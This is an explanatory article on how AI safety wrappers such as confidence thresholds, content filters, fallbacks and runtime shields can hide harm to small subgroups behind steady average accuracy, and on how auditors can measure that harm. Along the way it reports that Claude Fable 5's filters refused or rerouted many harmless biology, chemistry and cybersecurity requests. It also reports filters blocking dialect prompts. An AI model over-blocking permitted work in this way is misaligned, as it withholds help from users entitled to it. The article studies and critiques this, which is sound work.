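# How safety filters and fallbacks can move failures onto rare subgroups while average accuracy holds

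## What safety wrappers do and how an average hides a small group

A safety wrapper is any component around an AI model that can block, withhold, change or reroute its output for safety reasons. The base model is the model without a wrapper. The fallback is what happens when a wrapper intercepts a case. A human may decide, the system may take a default action, another model may answer, or the user may get a refusal.

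Switching on a safety wrapper can make results much worse for a small subgroup while accuracy over all cases holds steady, so the natural check of comparing overall accuracy before and after can miss the harm. A subgroup here is a set of cases that share something, such as a demographic trait, a diagnosis, a dialect or a rare state of a controlled system. This happens partly because of arithmetic and partly because of how the different kinds of wrapper work.

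### Kinds of wrapper

The simplest kind is a confidence threshold on a diagnostic model. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and the system shows the answer only if the score is high enough. Otherwise the model abstains. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a model that reads chest X-rays for pleural effusion, which is excess fluid around the lungs. One patient has the condition, but the model answers "negative" with a confidence of 0.7. The threshold is 0.8, so the system withholds the answer and a doctor makes the diagnosis. The wrapper caught a mistake here, but it would also have withheld a correct answer with a confidence of 0.7, because it checks only the confidence score.

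A content filter is usually a separate, smaller model that sorts requests or replies into harmful and harmless. When Anthropic released its chatbot model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, yet they caught most requests about biology and chemistry. A group's interception rate is the share of its cases that a wrapper intercepts, and it can be very far from the overall rate, as it was here. The overall rate also depends on the mix of users and requests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded rerouting on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions.

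The same filter can have more than one fallback, so what happens to a biologist's filtered request can depend on how they reach the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, people who used Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps were switched to the substitute model automatically, while developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had enabled rerouting.

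Shields are used in systems that act repeatedly, where one bad action changes the situation for the next. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and the resulting rule is called its policy. A shield checks the policy's action at run time and replaces or penalises it if a fixed rule or a forecast marks it as unsafe. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield for simulated patients with diabetes and described it as a "runtime wrapper". If blood glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks all insulin and orders carbohydrates. At 80 mg/dL or above, a second model forecasts glucose under each of the doses the policy is most likely to choose, and the shield makes a dose less likely if its forecast leaves the safe range. Between the two levels, the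 shield does not change the policy's action, because small noise in that range can make the shield overreact.

Controllers of this sort are usually measured by the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, since they give no right answers to count. The discussion below uses accuracy, but its reasoning about groups also applies to this measure.

### What to count

Three measures are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of cases in which the wrapper lets the model's own answer through. Selective accuracy is accuracy on those cases only. End-to-end accuracy is accuracy on all cases, including those the fallback handled.

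For a confidence threshold, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, give exact forms. Write ŷ for the model's prediction, y for the true label, ĉ for the confidence and τ for the threshold. Coverage is P(ĉ ≥ τ), the probability that the confidence reaches the threshold. Selective accuracy is P(ŷ = y | ĉ ≥ τ), the probability that the prediction is right given that it got through. Restricting both to the cases of one group g gives group coverage, P(ĉ ≥ τ | g), and group selective accuracy, P(ŷ = y | g, ĉ ≥ τ). End-to-end accuracy needs one more ingredient, the accuracy of the fallback on the cases it receives:

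end-to-end accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × fallback accuracy

Suppose a base model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right. A threshold lets 800 of its answers through, and 760 of those are right, so coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is 95%. Doctors read the other 200. If they get 150 right, the whole system is right on 910 cases, or 91%, slightly better than the base model's 90%. If they get only 120 right, the system is right on 880 cases, or 88%, which is worse than the base model alone. Researchers typically report coverage and selective accuracy for models that abstain, and both are the same in either case.

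The measures can also differ in practice. *The Batch* reported that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks its filters diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Someone choosing a system for this kind of work would see the 22.0% figure, but if the filters regularly flagged their work, their pass rate would be closer to 17.6%.

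A wrapper over-blocks when it intercepts correct or harmless output, and under-blocks when it lets through wrong or harmful output. Adjusting a threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other, and developers sometimes choose to over-block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, a band of requests that the filter blocks even though they are very likely harmless. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's testing, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

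Speakers of the same dialect can face too much blocking in one product and too little in another. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators with pairs of prompts that asked for the same picture in different dialects of English. One pair described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. One filter gave the standard American English version a toxicity score of 0.07 and the African American Vernacular English version 0.69, above its 0.5 threshold for flagging a prompt. A different filter caught fewer of the harmful prompts when they were written in African American Vernacular English.

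### Why the total barely moves

If every case belongs to exactly one group, overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the cases. In symbols, A = Σ p_g A_g, where p_g is the share of group g and A_g is its accuracy.

Take a base model that is right 90% of the time for everyone. After the developer adds a wrapper, end-to-end accuracy falls to 70% in a group that makes up 1% of cases and rises to 90.3% for the rest. The new total is

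0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 90.3% = 0.70% + 89.40% = 90.10%

Overall accuracy has gone up by a tenth of a point. In the small group the error rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%.

Out of 100,000 cases, 1,000 belong to the small group. Errors in that group rise from 100 to 300, while errors in the other 99,000 cases fall from 9,900 to 9,603. The system makes 97 fewer errors overall, which looks like a modest success even though errors in the small group have tripled.

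The same thing can happen with other numbers. A group with 1% of the cases can change overall accuracy by at most one point. Its 20-point loss in the example lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, and a gain of just over 0.2 points among everyone else offsets that. If the group were smaller, the same gain elsewhere could offset an even larger loss.

Selective accuracy counts only answered cases, so a small group has even less weight in it if the wrapper intercepts many of that group's cases. If coverage is 90% for most people and 20% for the 1% group, that group supplies only about 0.2% of the answered cases.

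Published scores for Fable 5 show a similar pattern. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the evaluator's page on the model, reports that the model refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company ran the tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *The Batch* compared the results with a version that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall Vals Index fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. GPQA Diamond is not part of the index, so the identity does not link the two numbers directly, but a buyer who looked only at the index would have seen almost no drop.

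The next version of the model showed the same pattern. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting tasks that needed the fallback as failures lowers the index from 67.87% to 66.85%. On one test, SRE Bench, it lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, because 195 of the 262 tasks needed the fallback. The lower scores apply to a system that refuses when the filter is triggered. If the filter passes the task to a capable substitute model instead, much of the loss disappears.

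### How a group comes to lose

One way a wrapper can harm a small group is by over-blocking, or intercepting correct answers. The group then depends on the fallback to be correct too, and even when it is, people may wait longer or get less help. Content filters that react to a dialect cause harm this way, as do confidence thresholds on models that assign low confidence to correct answers about rare conditions.

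Confident errors are another route. A threshold stops only low-confidence mistakes, so if a model gives wrong answers about a group with high confidence, the filter lets them through. The base model would have made these errors too, but the group misses the protection that others get. It may also suffer if staff trust the remaining answers more because they have passed a safety check. Both routes can operate at once. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found intensive-care models that had low confidence when right and high confidence when wrong, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data.

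Finally, the fallback may do worse than the base model would have done. This is easy to overlook because a fallback tends to look cautious. Kwon and colleagues also tried a simpler shield that followed fixed rules, and it often left simulated patients worse off than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low. The shield then called for food, and glucose swung back up.

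Human fallbacks need the same scrutiny. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that clinicians missed more needed treatments when they knew the AI had abstained than when they worked without AI, so their unaided accuracy is a poor estimate of their accuracy as a fallback. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that abstention in credit and criminal justice creates a "two-track decision process", in which some people get AI-assisted decisions and others get unaided human ones. Under-represented groups are more likely to get the unaided ones, and whether that hurts them depends on how good those decisions are.

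### Created, widened or inherited

Suppose an auditor finds that a system with a wrapper is right 70% of the time for a small group and 90.3% of the time for everyone else. This finding doesn't show that the wrapper caused the difference, because it is consistent with three different histories, shown here with invented figures.

| What happened to the gap | Base model: small group | Base model: everyone else | With wrapper: small group | With wrapper: everyone else |
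|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapper created it | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90.3% |
| The wrapper widened it | 80% | 90% | 70% | 90.3% |
| The base model already had it | 70% | 90.3% | 70% | 90.3% |

The last two columns are identical in every row, so we can tell the three claims apart only by looking at results for the base model, however much data we have about the finished system.

To show that a wrapper created a gap, an auditor needs evidence that the base model treats the groups about equally on the same cases and that the gap appears once the wrapper is on. Kim and colleagues have such evidence for image generators. Dialect made little difference to the generator itself, and the safety components that process the prompt text introduced the unequal treatment.

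To show that a gap widened, an audit has to measure it before and after and test the change. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can widen gaps. But a gap can also widen when both groups improve. If a small group's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% while everyone else's rises from 90% to 95%, the gap grows from 10 points to 13. People may still object to that result, but it differs from the case in the table, where the small group's accuracy fell. An audit that reports only gaps cannot distinguish the two cases, so it should also report the change in each group's accuracy.

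If a gap between subgroups appears in the base model's own results and stays about the same when the wrapper is turned on, that is evidence that the system inherited the gap from the model. Such gaps can be large. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracy from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups of a clinical model's cases, although part of that spread may reflect how common the condition was in each subgroup. If a model like that had a wrapper that intercepted almost nothing, auditors who tested only the finished system could easily blame the wrapper for the gap.

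A wrapper can widen an accuracy gap between groups because the base model already has one. When Jones and colleagues trained base models to have similar accuracy across groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group. Where an existing gap is the cause, fixing the base model may be more useful than fixing the wrapper.

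## Comparing the system with and without the wrapper

To measure a wrapper's effect on a group, an auditor runs the same cases through the system with the wrapper off and then on. Comparing last year's results with this year's is a poor substitute for this paired test, because the mix of patients or requests may have changed in between.

### What to record

For each case, the auditor records the group, whether the base model was right, whether the wrapper intercepted the case and, if so, whether the fallback was right. Many models can answer the same question differently on a second try, so the auditor should save the base model's answer and apply the wrapper to it. Otherwise some of the differences will be due to chance. When a controller acts repeatedly, one intervention changes every later situation, so the auditor has to pair whole runs from the same starting point.

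Write B = 1 if the base model is right on a case and 0 if it is wrong, and F in the same way for the fallback. Let I = 1 if the wrapper intercepts the case and 0 if it doesn't. With the wrapper on, the system's result S is the fallback's result for an intercepted case and the base model's result for any other:

S = (1 − I) × B + I × F

Subtracting B gives the change the wrapper makes to that case:

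S − B = I × (F − B)

This is zero for every case the wrapper lets through. Averaging over all the cases in a group gives

change in the group's accuracy = r × (f − b)

Here r is the group's interception rate, f is the fallback's accuracy on the group's intercepted cases, and b is the accuracy the base model would have had on those cases. A wrapper lowers a group's accuracy exactly when the bracket is negative, meaning that the fallback is less accurate on the intercepted cases than the base model would have been.

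The interception rate affects the size of the change but not its direction. A group that the wrapper intercepts very often can do better with the wrapper than without it if its cases go to a good fallback. Two groups with the same interception rate can also fare very differently.

The value of b should be the base model's accuracy on the cases the wrapper picks out, not on the whole group, because the wrapper doesn't choose cases at random. If it mostly picks out the model's mistakes, b is low and even a mediocre fallback improves accuracy, but if it picks out correct answers, the fallback has to be very good just to match the base model.

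The formula also assumes that people use the remaining answers as they did before. If doctors trust those answers more once the wrapper is on, the auditor needs to compare the doctors' final decisions on all cases with the wrapper off and on.

### A worked example

Suppose a diagnostic system handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 belong to a rare group. The figures are invented.

| | Majority | Rare group | All cases |
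|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Base model right | 9,016 | 160 | 9,176 |
| Cases intercepted | 490 | 60 | 550 |
| Base model right on intercepted cases | 343 | 50 | 393 |
| Fallback right on intercepted cases | 368 | 36 | 404 |
| Whole system right, wrapper on | 9,041 | 146 | 9,187 |
| Accuracy, wrapper off | 92.0% | 80.0% | 91.76% |
| Accuracy, wrapper on | 92.3% | 73.0% | 91.87% |

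In the majority group, the wrapper intercepts 5% of cases. The base model would have been right on 70% of them and the fallback is right on 75.1%, so the wrapper raises accuracy by 5% × (75.1% − 70%), or about 0.26 points. In the rare group, the wrapper intercepts 30% of cases. The base model would have been right on 83.3% of them and the fallback is right on 60%, so the wrapper lowers accuracy by 30% × (83.3% − 60%), or about 7 points.

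The overall figures don't show this. The system gets 11 more cases right than before. Selective accuracy, which counts only the answers the wrapper let through, is 92.9% (8,783 of 9,450), which also looks better than the base model's 91.76%. Even the rare group's selective accuracy is misleading, because at 78.6% (110 of 140) it looks like a small drop from 80%.

Most of the loss on rare cases comes from the weak fallback. In the table, the base model was right on 83.3% of the rare cases that the wrapper intercepted, slightly more than its 80% for the whole group, so the wrapper was no better than chance at finding mistakes there. But even if the wrapper had picked 60 rare cases at random, the base model would have been right on about 48 of them, and a fallback that got 36 right would still have lost 12.

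Case-by-case records show how many correct answers the fallback spoiled and how many wrong ones it repaired, which before-and-after totals don't show. In the table, the rare group has 14 fewer correct results. The fallback could have spoiled 14 correct answers and repaired none, or spoiled 24 and repaired 10. In the second case, 24 people got a wrong result they would otherwise have avoided. The auditor should report both counts. Together with the size of the group, they also affect how certain the estimate is.

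### Choosing the measure

Selective accuracy helps someone who has an answer from the model judge how far to trust it. End-to-end accuracy is the better starting point for deciding whether a group is better or worse off.

Accuracy has a serious weakness because it counts a missed disease and a false alarm as the same mistake. Partly for this reason, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) advise against using the gap in overall accuracy between groups in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. Their review of 42 publications found 63 fairness metrics, only 19 of them designed for health care. They also object that accuracy depends on a decision threshold, which developers may have chosen for no clinical reason. The first objection still applies when auditing a wrapper, but the second matters less because the threshold in use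 is part of what the auditor wants to test.

The interception formula works for each type of error separately. To find the change in sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system identifies), the auditor applies the formula only to the sick patients in the group. Applying it only to the healthy patients gives the change in specificity (the share of healthy patients the system clears). The formula doesn't work for positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct), because the wrapper can change which patients get a positive result.

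For a wrapper that refuses requests, the share of correct answers withheld is often the clearest measure. In the example, the wrapper withholds 50 of the base model's 160 correct answers in the rare group (31%) and 343 of 9,016 in the majority (3.8%). If the fallback were a flat refusal and every request were harmless, f would be zero and the rare group's accuracy would fall by 30% × 83.3%, or 25 points. Refusing is the right result when a request is harmful, so an audit of a content filter should keep harmful and harmless requests separate.

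#### Weighing errors by their severity

Some errors do far more damage than others. Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, takes account of this by subtracting false alarms from correctly identified patients after giving the false alarms a smaller weight:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) ÷ number of patients

The weight w comes from the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors would treat anyone with a risk above 10%, w is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, which means they would accept nine false alarms to find one more sick patient.

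Suppose a wrapper prevents 8 false alarms in a group of 200 but causes 4 more missed diagnoses. Accuracy rises by 2 points. If each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a missed diagnosis, net benefit changes by (−4 + 8/9) ÷ 200, or about −0.016. That is as bad as missing about 1.6 more sick patients per 100 people with no change in false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures and includes net benefit in its short list of what to report. Among the metrics in the review by Matos and colleagues, only a version of net benefit calculated for subgroups was designed to measure clinical usefulness.

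The same kind of error can also do more harm in one group than in another. In the 10,000-case example, the majority gains 25 correct results and the rare group loses 14. If an error in the rare group does more than about 1.8 times (25/14) as much harm as an error in the majority, the wrapper increases total harm.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate this kind of break-even ratio for net benefit in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*. Their example is SCORE2, a model that estimates the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or other cardiovascular event. They compared giving cholesterol-lowering treatment only to people whose estimated risk was above 3% with treating everyone. Using the model raised net benefit by 0.00345 among women and lowered it by 0.00160 among men. With equal numbers of women and men, overall net benefit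 rose by 0.00092.

That overall gain would become a loss if treatment did more than 2.156 times as much good for a man who needed it as for a woman who needed it. Trial evidence suggested a ratio of about 1.87, so the conclusion still narrowly favoured the model. The researchers chose the 3% threshold to illustrate the problem, and they note that poorly calibrated risk estimates may explain the loss among men, so the result isn't evidence against SCORE2. An auditor can use the same method. If every group's result moves in the same direction, no weighting of the groups can reverse the overall conclusion. If some groups gain and others lose, the audit should report the break-even ratio and let clinicians judge whether the real one might exceed it.

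#### Comparing a group with itself

Some measures differ between groups even when the model works equally well for both. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* gives results for a model on almost 200,000 hospital visits. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities (lower is better), was 0.12 for all patients and 0.20 for those with severe kidney disease. The paper attributes such differences largely to how common the outcome was. Among the kidney patients, 42% of visits ended in the outcome the model was predicting, compared with 17% overall.

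*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses simulations to test one remedy, which is to reweight the groups so that their cases are more alike before comparing them. Reweighting is less necessary in a paired test, because the kidney patients are the same people with the wrapper off or on. The rate of the outcome therefore can't explain a change in their end-to-end results, though it can explain a change in their selective results, because the wrapper changes which patients are counted.

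Comparing each group's results with and without the wrapper also keeps the focus on whether the wrapper has made anyone worse off. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* warns that efforts to make algorithms fair often worsen results for the groups the algorithms served well, without improving results for the others. Matos and colleagues suggest aiming for a minimum acceptable level of performance in every group rather than equal performance.

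### Overall scores that don't average

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its subgroup values, as it is for accuracy. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) collects several definitions of collapsibility, including this one. Some of the most popular scores for prediction models aren't collapsible.

The best-known measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The two people being compared may come from different groups.

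*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) breaks overall AUC for two groups into four parts. Call the groups 0 and 1. Let p₀ and p₁ be their shares of the people with the condition, and n₀ and n₁ their shares of the people without it. Then

AUC = p₀n₀ × AUC₀ + p₁n₁ × AUC₁ + p₁n₀ × xAUC₁₀ + p₀n₁ × xAUC₀₁

The term xAUC₁₀ is the probability that a person from group 1 who has the condition gets a higher score than a person from group 0 who doesn't, and xAUC₀₁ is the same probability with the groups swapped. The groups' own AUCs don't contain this information, so they aren't enough to calculate the overall AUC.

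Overall AUC can be well below the AUC within each group. In a small example, a sick patient in group 0 has a score of 0.9 and a healthy one has 0.6, while in group 1 a sick patient has 0.4 and a healthy one has 0.1. The model ranks the patients within each group perfectly, so each group has an AUC of 1. But overall AUC is 0.75, because the sick patient in group 1 scores lower than the healthy patient in group 0, which makes one of the four sick-healthy pairs wrong. If a wrapper adds 0.3 to every score in group 1, overall AUC rises to 1, although the ranking within each group is unchanged.

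Overall AUC can also be higher than the AUC of every subgroup, because it isn't an average of them. In the cardiology study, it was 0.77 for all patients and between 0.72 and 0.74 in each of the seven subgroups listed. The subgroups overlap and leave some patients out, so part of the difference may come from patients in none of them.

Guessing a subgroup's AUC from the overall AUC is just as risky. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) examines models that score outputs to detect failures. In one set of tests, the scorers had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 when measured directly on the kind of failure each was supposed to detect, but their overall AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.58, close to chance. Those failures made up such a small share of the total that the overall AUC was compatible with any AUC from 0 to 1 on them.

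A more basic problem with using AUC to test a confidence threshold is that the threshold withholds answers without changing the model's scores, so AUC over all cases is the same with the wrapper on or off. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUC across groups to check how well a model ranks patients. This may well help find gaps in the base model, but it can't show what happened to the patients whose answers the wrapper withheld. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, also points out that a high overall AUC doesn't rule out large differences in missed diagnoses between groups.

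The cross-group terms matter most when people from different groups compete for the same thing, such as a place on a waiting list. Ten groups produce 90 of these terms, too many for most reports. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single figure for each group that still reflects its ranking against the others. Matos and colleagues currently advise against the original cross-group measure, partly because it lacks thorough clinical validation.

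Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what happens. *meval* (2025), a paper on statistical tools for testing models, explains that its value depends strongly on the number of cases. A small group can therefore look badly calibrated simply because it is small, and a wrapper that removes many of a group's cases can shift the group's score in the same way.

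### Reporting how often each group is intercepted

Interception rates are worth publishing for every group, even though they don't show whether the wrapper helped or hurt the group. An auditor can calculate them from the system's logs on the first day, because the calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give an example of this kind of report. Their system combines a simple scoring formula, which a lender can explain to a customer, with a machine-learning correction that is much harder to explain. They counted a person as routed to the opaque part of the model if less than 70% of that person's prediction came from the simple formula.

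They tested the system on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Its overall AUC was 0.869, close to the 0.873 of a pure machine-learning model and the 0.854 of the simple formula alone. The routing rates revealed much larger differences:

| Groups compared | Difference in the share routed to the opaque part |
|---|---|
| Rural and urban | 18 points higher for rural people |
| Primary schooling or less, and secondary or more | 32 points higher for people with less schooling |
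| Uganda and Kenya | 22 points higher for Ugandans |
| Women and men | Almost none |

These figures show unequal routing, but they don't show that anyone received a worse decision. Everyone got a prediction from the same combined model, and no human or substitute took over. The results also don't directly describe loan decisions, because the data recorded whether people had a bank account, which the researchers used as a stand-in for whether a lender would consider them at all. Part of the pattern may follow from how the researchers defined the 70% share. That share tends to be high for people the simple formula rates as likely to have an account, so groups with fewer account holders would tend to end up in the opaque part anyway.

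Kanziga and colleagues also warn against reading fairness scores calculated inside one part of the model as a measure of fairness there, because the model's routing partly determines who ends up in that part. Selective accuracy has the same weakness. In the worked example, the rare group's selective accuracy covers only the 140 cases that the wrapper let through, and these may differ in many ways from the majority's answered cases. The routing rate avoids this problem because it covers everyone in the group.

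### When the wrapper can't be switched off

The paired test only requires a record of what the base model would have answered. A hospital can therefore run it even if it is unwilling to show doctors answers that its safety filter would have withheld, and a company can run it without releasing harmful output.

With shadow logging, the wrapper works as usual, but the system also saves the base model's answer to each intercepted case without acting on it. The auditor can leave out answers that the wrapper lets through when calculating the change in accuracy, because they don't contribute to it. If a filter blocks a request before the model has produced anything, the developer can save the request and run it later in a closed test system.

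If reviewers can't check every intercepted case, they can check a random sample. Suppose a group has 2,000 cases and the wrapper intercepts 600 of them. Reviewers examine a random 150 of the 600 and find that the base model was right on 125 and the fallback on 90. The estimated change in the group's accuracy is 30% × (90 − 125) ÷ 150, a loss of 7 percentage points.

The auditor should draw a separate sample for each group. Only 60 of the 550 intercepted cases in the worked example belong to the rare group, so a single random sample of 100 would include about 11 of them. Complaints and appeals can't replace a random sample, because the people who complain may differ from those who give up.

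Reviewers should judge the two answers without knowing which came from the fallback, and they need evidence of the correct answer that doesn't depend on the fallback's decision. If a doctor doesn't order a test for a patient who has a disease, the patient's record may never show the disease, and the decision will look correct. Where doctors test one group less often than others, these missed diagnoses can hide the harm the audit is meant to find.

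An outside auditor may not have access to the base model's answers. If they know a group's interception rate and the fallback's accuracy, they can still set limits on the wrapper's effect, because the base model's accuracy on the intercepted cases must be between 0% and 100%. For the rare group in the example, the change in accuracy could be anything from a loss of 12 points, 30% × (60% − 100%), to a gain of 18 points, 30% × (60% − 0%). This range is too wide to tell whether the wrapper harmed the group, but it shows that the group lost at most 12 points. If a loss that large would be unacceptable, the auditor has good grounds to ask the developer for the missing answers.

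## Choosing the subgroups and collecting enough cases

The paired comparison works for any group of cases, so an auditor has to choose the groups. The audit can't reveal harm to a group that nobody defined, and the result for a group with only a handful of cases will be unreliable.

### Groups based on recorded traits

Most audits start with the traits already in the records, which are usually demographic. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI. Ninety percent of them defined groups by demographic traits, mostly sex (67%) and race or ethnicity (64%). Only 19% used socioeconomic traits such as income or insurance, 14% used clinical ones such as a diagnosis or tumour size, 5% used features of the hospital or scanner, and none used disability. The search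 covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so the review included only studies by researchers who were already thinking about bias.

Testing a model only by demographic group can overlook failures that depend on the disease or the image. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested models that classify suspicious areas on mammograms. The models were more likely to miss an abnormality if it showed architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of shape, even after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Race had no significant association with misses. Breast density affected false alarms but not misses, so the group most at risk depended on the type of error.

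People who use a system can often suggest clinical groups to check. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care and collected 11 groups that might be at risk. For a tool that flags unnecessary blood tests, clinicians suggested patients on blood thinners and patients on dialysis. For a tool that reads heart traces, a developer suggested young Black athletes, whose healthy traces can look like heart disease. A patient worried that a tool for preventing readmissions would work poorly for people with limited English, a group that none of the 73 studies had looked at. An audit would still need to test these suspicions. Clinical groups also leave out people with undiagnosed conditions.

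Language is harder to audit from records because a "preferred language" field doesn't distinguish dialects. Auditors can instead use matched prompts, as Kim and colleagues did for image generators. Hospital and scanner are easier to look up, but hospitals differ in both their patients and their equipment, so a gap between two sites could come from either.

Cases with missing information can also form a subgroup. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It identified 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% when the patient's age was missing. Both figures are rough, because a manual check suggested that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong. Still, an auditor who dropped incomplete records would have missed the difference.

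If a trait is unrecorded for nearly everyone, a second model may be able to estimate it. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predict traits such as age band and image quality from medical images, then use a small set of images with known traits to correct the predicted probabilities. Random mistakes in these predictions tend to make real gaps between subgroups look smaller.

#### Intersections

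Harm can also be concentrated where traits overlap. Roller and colleagues tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using a score that is higher when the model identifies more of the patients who die and raises fewer false alarms. The score was 0.61 overall, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of the drop may be because this score tends to be lower in groups with lower death rates. Among Black patients, 9% died, compared with 13% overall.

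Intersecting subgroups quickly leaves few cases in each one. Five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and four types of insurance make 200 combinations. Ten thousand cases would give an average of 50 each, and the rarest combinations would have far fewer. It's usually better to choose a few intersections in advance, for a stated reason, than to test them all.

### Hidden stratification

Sometimes the records don't contain the trait that defines an important subgroup. The label "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) covers cases that look very different on an X-ray, and a model can do well on the common ones while failing on the rest. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

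One model for detecting pneumothorax had an overall AUC of 0.87, but its AUC was 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had a drain, so these easier cases largely determined the overall score.

A radiologist discovered this by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. A rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice such a pattern.

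Experts can instead write a more detailed list of categories in advance and label the test cases with it. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures, they found that a model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall but only 90.0% for subtle fractures, though there were just 38 of those. Detailed labelling takes a lot of expert time, and it misses any category the experts didn't think of.

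The researchers also tried a clustering algorithm, which grouped images by the model's internal features. It worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the subsets the researchers already knew about.

### Finding groups by algorithm

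*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, published in October 2026, tests clustering on a much larger scale. The researchers used 223,228 chest X-rays to train and test a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They also ran the images through CLIP, a general-purpose model that turns images into lists of numbers. Using one part of the data, an algorithm then formed 15 groups of images with similar CLIP features and similar predictions from the cardiomegaly model. The researchers measured performance in those groups on 22,281 other images. Forming the groups didn't require the correct diagnoses, so a hospital could do it with unlabelled images.

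| | 15 discovered groups | 17 groups from recorded traits |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Range of sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 11 | 8 |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from the rest | 7 | 6 |

The recorded traits included image type and other medical findings as well as demographics. The gaps by demographics alone were smaller still. Accuracy was 88% for men and 87% for women, and ranged from 83% to 87% across the three racial groups listed.

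The table probably overstates the advantage of discovered groups, because the clustering used the model's own predictions. The least accurate group consisted largely of images that the model had called positive, so its sensitivity was almost bound to be high (98%) and its specificity low (2%). This shows that many of the model's positive calls were wrong, but it doesn't identify a kind of patient on whom the model does poorly. Poor results in other groups are harder to attribute to the clustering. In one that contained many men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was only 10%, plus or minus 10 points.

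Some groups had no clear description. Two with similar recorded traits differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and the researchers couldn't say why. When they replaced CLIP's image features with those from a version trained on biomedical data, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the more general problem that training encourages deep networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how an image was taken. If those differences cause errors, clustering on the network's features may miss the errors.

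An auditor who uses clustering to check a wrapper should look for groups whose accuracy falls when the wrapper is turned on. Searching only for groups with low accuracy may just find gaps that the base model already had.

### What a clean result can hide

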